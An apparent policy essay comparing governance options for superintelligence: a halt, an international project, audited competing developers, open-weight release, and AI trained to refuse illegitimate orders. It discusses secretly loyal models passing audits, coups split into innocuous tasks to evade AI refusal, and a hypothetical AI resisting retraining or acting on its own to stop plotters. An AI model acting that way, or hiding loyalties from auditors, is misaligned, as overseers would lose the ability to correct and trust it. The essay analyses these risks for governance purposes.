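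Enforcing a halt would give governments new powers of inspection, though watching large data centres is far less intrusive than watching people. Inspectors would have more to monitor as better methods let developers do the same work with fewer chips. A more serious danger is that a government might stop the companies but exempt its own army. It would then have the only advanced programme, probably in secret, and control would be more concentrated than it is in the present race. A halt protects shared control only if it also covers governments and other countries can check that they comply.

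A cap on AI capability would also lead to more deaths from disease if superintelligence would have found cures sooner. For this reason, Bostrom and colleagues count timely progress among their requirements. Fewer people would die this way if AI below the cap could find many of the same cures.

Some companies now propose limits short of a halt. *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI's Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles: "evolving limits" on that gap, and proof of sufficient safeguards before AI passes each new capability threshold. Downes thinks this is a fancy way of having no limits. Whether he is right depends on who decides when the limits evolve. If OpenAI does, it could override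 the limits on its own progress.

### One international project

Governments could build superintelligence together and prohibit everyone else from building it. No laboratory would then have to cut safety tests to beat a rival, and countries without their own AI companies could have seats on the project's governing council.

The United States proposed something like this for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have required it to admit inspectors while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working.

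An AI project would face the same problem of who goes first. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so the American government would give up its lead, and China would have to trust a project that probably ran on American chips. *Keep the Future Human* argues that no existing institution could house such a system without inviting attack, because an AI under someone's control threatens all their adversaries.

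The council would hold the override, and member governments could replace its members. How much this meant to citizens would depend on the voting rules. Votes based on funding might let the United States control the project, while one vote per country would give Fiji as much say as India. Intelsat offers some precedent for a compromise. When it began building a shared satellite network in 1964, its American member had about 61% of the votes. A later treaty capped any member's share at 40%, because a global network needed other countries to take part. An AI project might not need other countries for as long, so they would have to get the cap before the project succeeded.

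Even with good voting rules, this is the riskiest arrangement if the council loses control or its members decide to keep power. No rival would have an AI that could oppose theirs. Many of the governments on the council would also be dictatorships, whose citizens could not remove their representatives.

### Several projects with outside auditors

The option closest to the present situation is to keep several competing developers and require auditors to inspect them. Each company's leaders control the override for its systems. Shareholders or a board can sometimes remove those leaders, but the public can't. Auditors provide information, which protects people only if someone else has the power to act on it.

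Who pays the auditor also matters. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. An AI auditor would have a similar reason to be agreeable if the company it audits chose it and could replace it.

Auditors could also test for the wrong thing. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors in the White House accord are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That is a sensible test for accidents, but a model designed to be secretly loyal to the chief executive would pass if it served him faithfully. To catch such a plot, auditors would have to ask whose orders a model obeys and who inside the company can use models that nobody outside has seen.

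Competition makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also encourages companies to hurry. Bostrom and colleagues warn that racing developers may be unwilling to accept delays for testing, or safeguards that make their systems slower. A regulator that imposed the same delay on everyone would reduce that pressure, at least among companies in its own country.

### Models that anyone can download

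The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify it. The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by about three months and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

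Open models reduce dependence on the companies that build them. If a Kenyan ministry runs its benefits system on a company's servers, the company can raise the price, change the model's values or switch it off. With an open model on its own computers, the ministry controls the override, and Kenyan voters can remove the minister.

Publishing a model's weights would spread the software more evenly than the power, because running the model takes chips. One organisation might have enough chips to run ten copies, and another enough to run a million. A few American companies own most of the chips, so they would still have the most power.

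Open models pose a safety problem because nobody can recall them once they are published. Anyone can train a published model further to remove its safeguards, and if it proves dangerous, copies will already be on thousands of computers. *Keep the Future Human* calls releasing very powerful systems for anyone to use an even worse plan than relying on built-in safeguards. The lag between closed and open models gives some protection, because companies can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before an open model can exploit them. This requires the closed developers to cooperate, and three months may not be long enough to repair a hospital's computers.

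Publishing a superintelligence would itself give up control of it. Each user might be able to stop their own copy, but no public body could stop them all, so a parliament that regretted the decision could do nothing about it. Open release is much easier to justify for models below that level, and a country could encourage it while prohibiting the release of more dangerous models.

### AI that refuses to help

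The officials who refused Nixon's order and the soldiers who refused to storm the Russian parliament could do so because their leaders needed them. Developers could train AI to refuse too. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks it to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always required, and to refuse to help with one "even if the request comes from Anthropic". To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it openly and through a fair process, and whether courts, elections and a free press will still be able to check it.

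OpenAI makes a related commitment in its Model Spec not to allow anyone to use its models for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". This mainly concerns what OpenAI will permit, whereas Anthropic's text also includes instructions for the model to follow if Anthropic breaks its promises.

Having AI refuse to help with a coup is much safer than having it actively prevent one, because refusal leaves the outcome to people, while an AI that fights the plotters has to decide who should govern. Even refusal needs judgement. Suppose a president declares an emergency after a riot and asks an AI to schedule troops for the capital. The order might be lawful and necessary, or the first step in cancelling an election. A careful plotter would split the work into hundreds of ordinary tasks, such as booking lorries and drafting rotas, and no single copy of the AI would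 see the whole plan.

The larger weakness is that the developer can still override the model. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to resist correction or retraining. If Claude concluded that the company was committing extreme misconduct, it should stop helping and become passive, but not sabotage or deceive. There is good reason for this, since a model that resisted retraining whenever it thought its makers were wicked would be very dangerous if it was wrong. But if the company's leaders wanted an obedient model, they could train one, so the refusal protects the public more from Anthropic's customers than from Anthropic.

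Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A coup would probably rely on specialised models, such as those an army uses. A government can also put a lot of pressure on a company that tries to limit how its models are used. In February 2026, the US defence secretary demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within a day, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, with what it said were similar limits.

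Companies currently write these rules and can rewrite them. The rules would be stronger if companies could not change them quietly. A law could require every developer to train its models, including those that governments buy, to refuse unconstitutional orders, and to let outside auditors test for exceptions. The public would then have some control over the rules through its legislature.

### Who gains control from American measures

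Most frontier developers are American, so the US government's decisions matter more than any other government's. Its measures so far have either left control with the companies or moved it to the president's administration.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, leaves control with those companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord refers vaguely to future laws, and Amodei called it only "a start".

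In December, the signatories accepted deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges are still voluntary.

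President Trump has considered a ten-person board to police AI safety, without saying who would sit on it. In October he set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* (2026) states that the force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February, to report on the risks and on what responsibility the federal government should take. A body led by the head of the intelligence services can understand secret threats, but it is an odd choice for giving the public a say.

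The Straits Times also reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Such donations are legal and don't prove any bargain. But Torges estimates that an alliance between a head of government and a leading AI company is one of the likelier routes to a takeover, so leaving oversight to private meetings between the two is a poor idea.

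The government also sees some models before the public does. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes agreements under which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates early versions of the three companies' models. An executive order in June then established voluntary federal reviews, with access up to 30 days before release. The details are secret, and in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others asked Trump to publish them.

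"Voluntary" may not be the right word for the government's early access to AI models. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Without published standards, outsiders could not tell whether the government had used this power well. Early access can help the government catch a dangerous model in time. It also gives the executive a few weeks with AI that Congress, the courts and the press don't have, and exclusive access is one factor that makes an AI-enabled coup easier.

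Congress has three serious proposals that would put government powers into law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who tests the models and how much the government could require:

| Proposal | Who tests models | What the government could require |
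|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, human oversight and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address superintelligence. Its tests would apply before a company used a model internally as well as before release. This matters for concentrated control because a company's leaders could misuse a powerful model without releasing it. Hashim and colleagues think the Act's limits on growth would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would not start for 18 months, and by some extrapolations superintelligence could arrive sooner.

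All three would move power from the companies to the executive, since the president appoints and can dismiss the commerce secretary. A president could use that power to block a critic's models and approve a friend's. The public would still gain something, because an elected legislature would have written the rules and a later one could amend them. FRONTIER sets no binding standards, so it gives the executive less power to abuse but also protects the public less.

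State governments are another check. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft that FRONTIER grew out of would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the draft's sponsors introduced its core as a separate bill on 23 July. None of the current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so California could still act if the federal government were too close to the companies.

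Courts could also check the executive. The Next Web reported that under a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That is a serious fault if the evidence takes months to collect, but requiring the government to go to court would also make it harder for a president to punish a disloyal company. A law could let the regulator stop a model immediately and require it to justify the order in court within, say, two weeks.

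In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for the states. These measures would share control more widely than the accord does, especially if the audit results were public. Other senators want simpler measures. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Kennedy's bill and Bernie Sanders's call to ban superintelligence. Neither had a timetable for a vote. A kill switch would give someone an override, so the important clause in any such bill is the one specifying who may use it.

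### What other countries have agreed, and what they can do

International agreements have so far focused on encouraging and studying AI. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can report on risks but can't tell any country what to do.

The United States and more than 80 other countries signed the New Delhi Declaration at a summit in India in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026). The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, focused on safety. The declaration, as quoted by MeriTalk, stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced that the American government rejected global governance in favour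 of "real AI sovereignty". For a country that depends on American models and chips, such sovereignty may mean choosing which American company to rely on.

The G20 countries met in North Carolina in September. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026) begins with productivity and industrial growth. All the members, including China and Russia, also endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise governments to regulate sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory agencies. The principles aren't binding. G20 leaders are due to adopt them formally in Florida in December. All three proposals in Congress would create the kind of agency the principles advise against.

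None of these agreements lets the people of one country stop a superintelligence in another. At the UN in September, developing countries asked for a bigger say in AI's future, and Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI safety. Such a treaty starts with general duties and adds firm limits later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to protect the ozone layer without requiring them to cut the chemicals that damaged it, and the Montreal Protocol limited those chemicals two years later. Ozone was an easier problem, because companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals.

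A few countries without frontier developers have real bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could make exports conditional on inspections, though both depend on the United States for their security and would find it hard to defy Washington. Countries that host large data centres could demand a right to inspect them. Jurisdictions with big markets can also set conditions for selling AI there, as the European Union does.

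Kenya has none of these advantages, but it can make sure its institutions can work without a foreign company's AI. It could run open models for essential services, keep officials who know how to write a budget themselves, and require contracts that let it change suppliers. It could also work with other countries to press for a treaty that guarantees a share of the benefits. These steps would protect its people from a supplier that raised prices or changed its model's values, but not from a superintelligence that nobody could override, whichever country built it.

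### The five options compared

The first four options are alternatives, at least for the most capable systems. Under any of them, developers could train AI to refuse illegitimate orders, though this would do little for open models because users can remove the training.

| Option | Dignity as standing | Domination | Concentration | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition or a halt | People keep whatever say they have now, and voters can lift the halt | No superintelligence to dominate anyone, but existing masters remain | Limited if it binds governments too; severe if one secretly exempts itself | Strongest protection while it holds, but delays cures |
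| One international project | Depends on whether citizens can replace the council's members | Very great if the council answers to nobody or loses the override | Highest, because no rival could resist | No race, but one failure could affect everyone |
| Several projects under outside audit | The public has a say only if elected bodies can act on the audits | Rivals restrain each company, but not the government above them | High already, and higher if one developer pulls far ahead | Audits catch some failures, but companies still have reason to hurry |
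| Open-weight models | Users decide for themselves but can't stop anyone else | Less dependence on one company, more exposure to everyone's misuse | Low for software, high for chips | Weakest for superintelligence, because nobody can recall it |
| AI that refuses illegitimate orders | Helps protect existing rights but gives nobody a new say | Restrains users more than the developer, who can retrain the model | Lower if outsiders can check for exceptions and secret loyalties | Depends on the AI's judgement and on people still being able to correct it |
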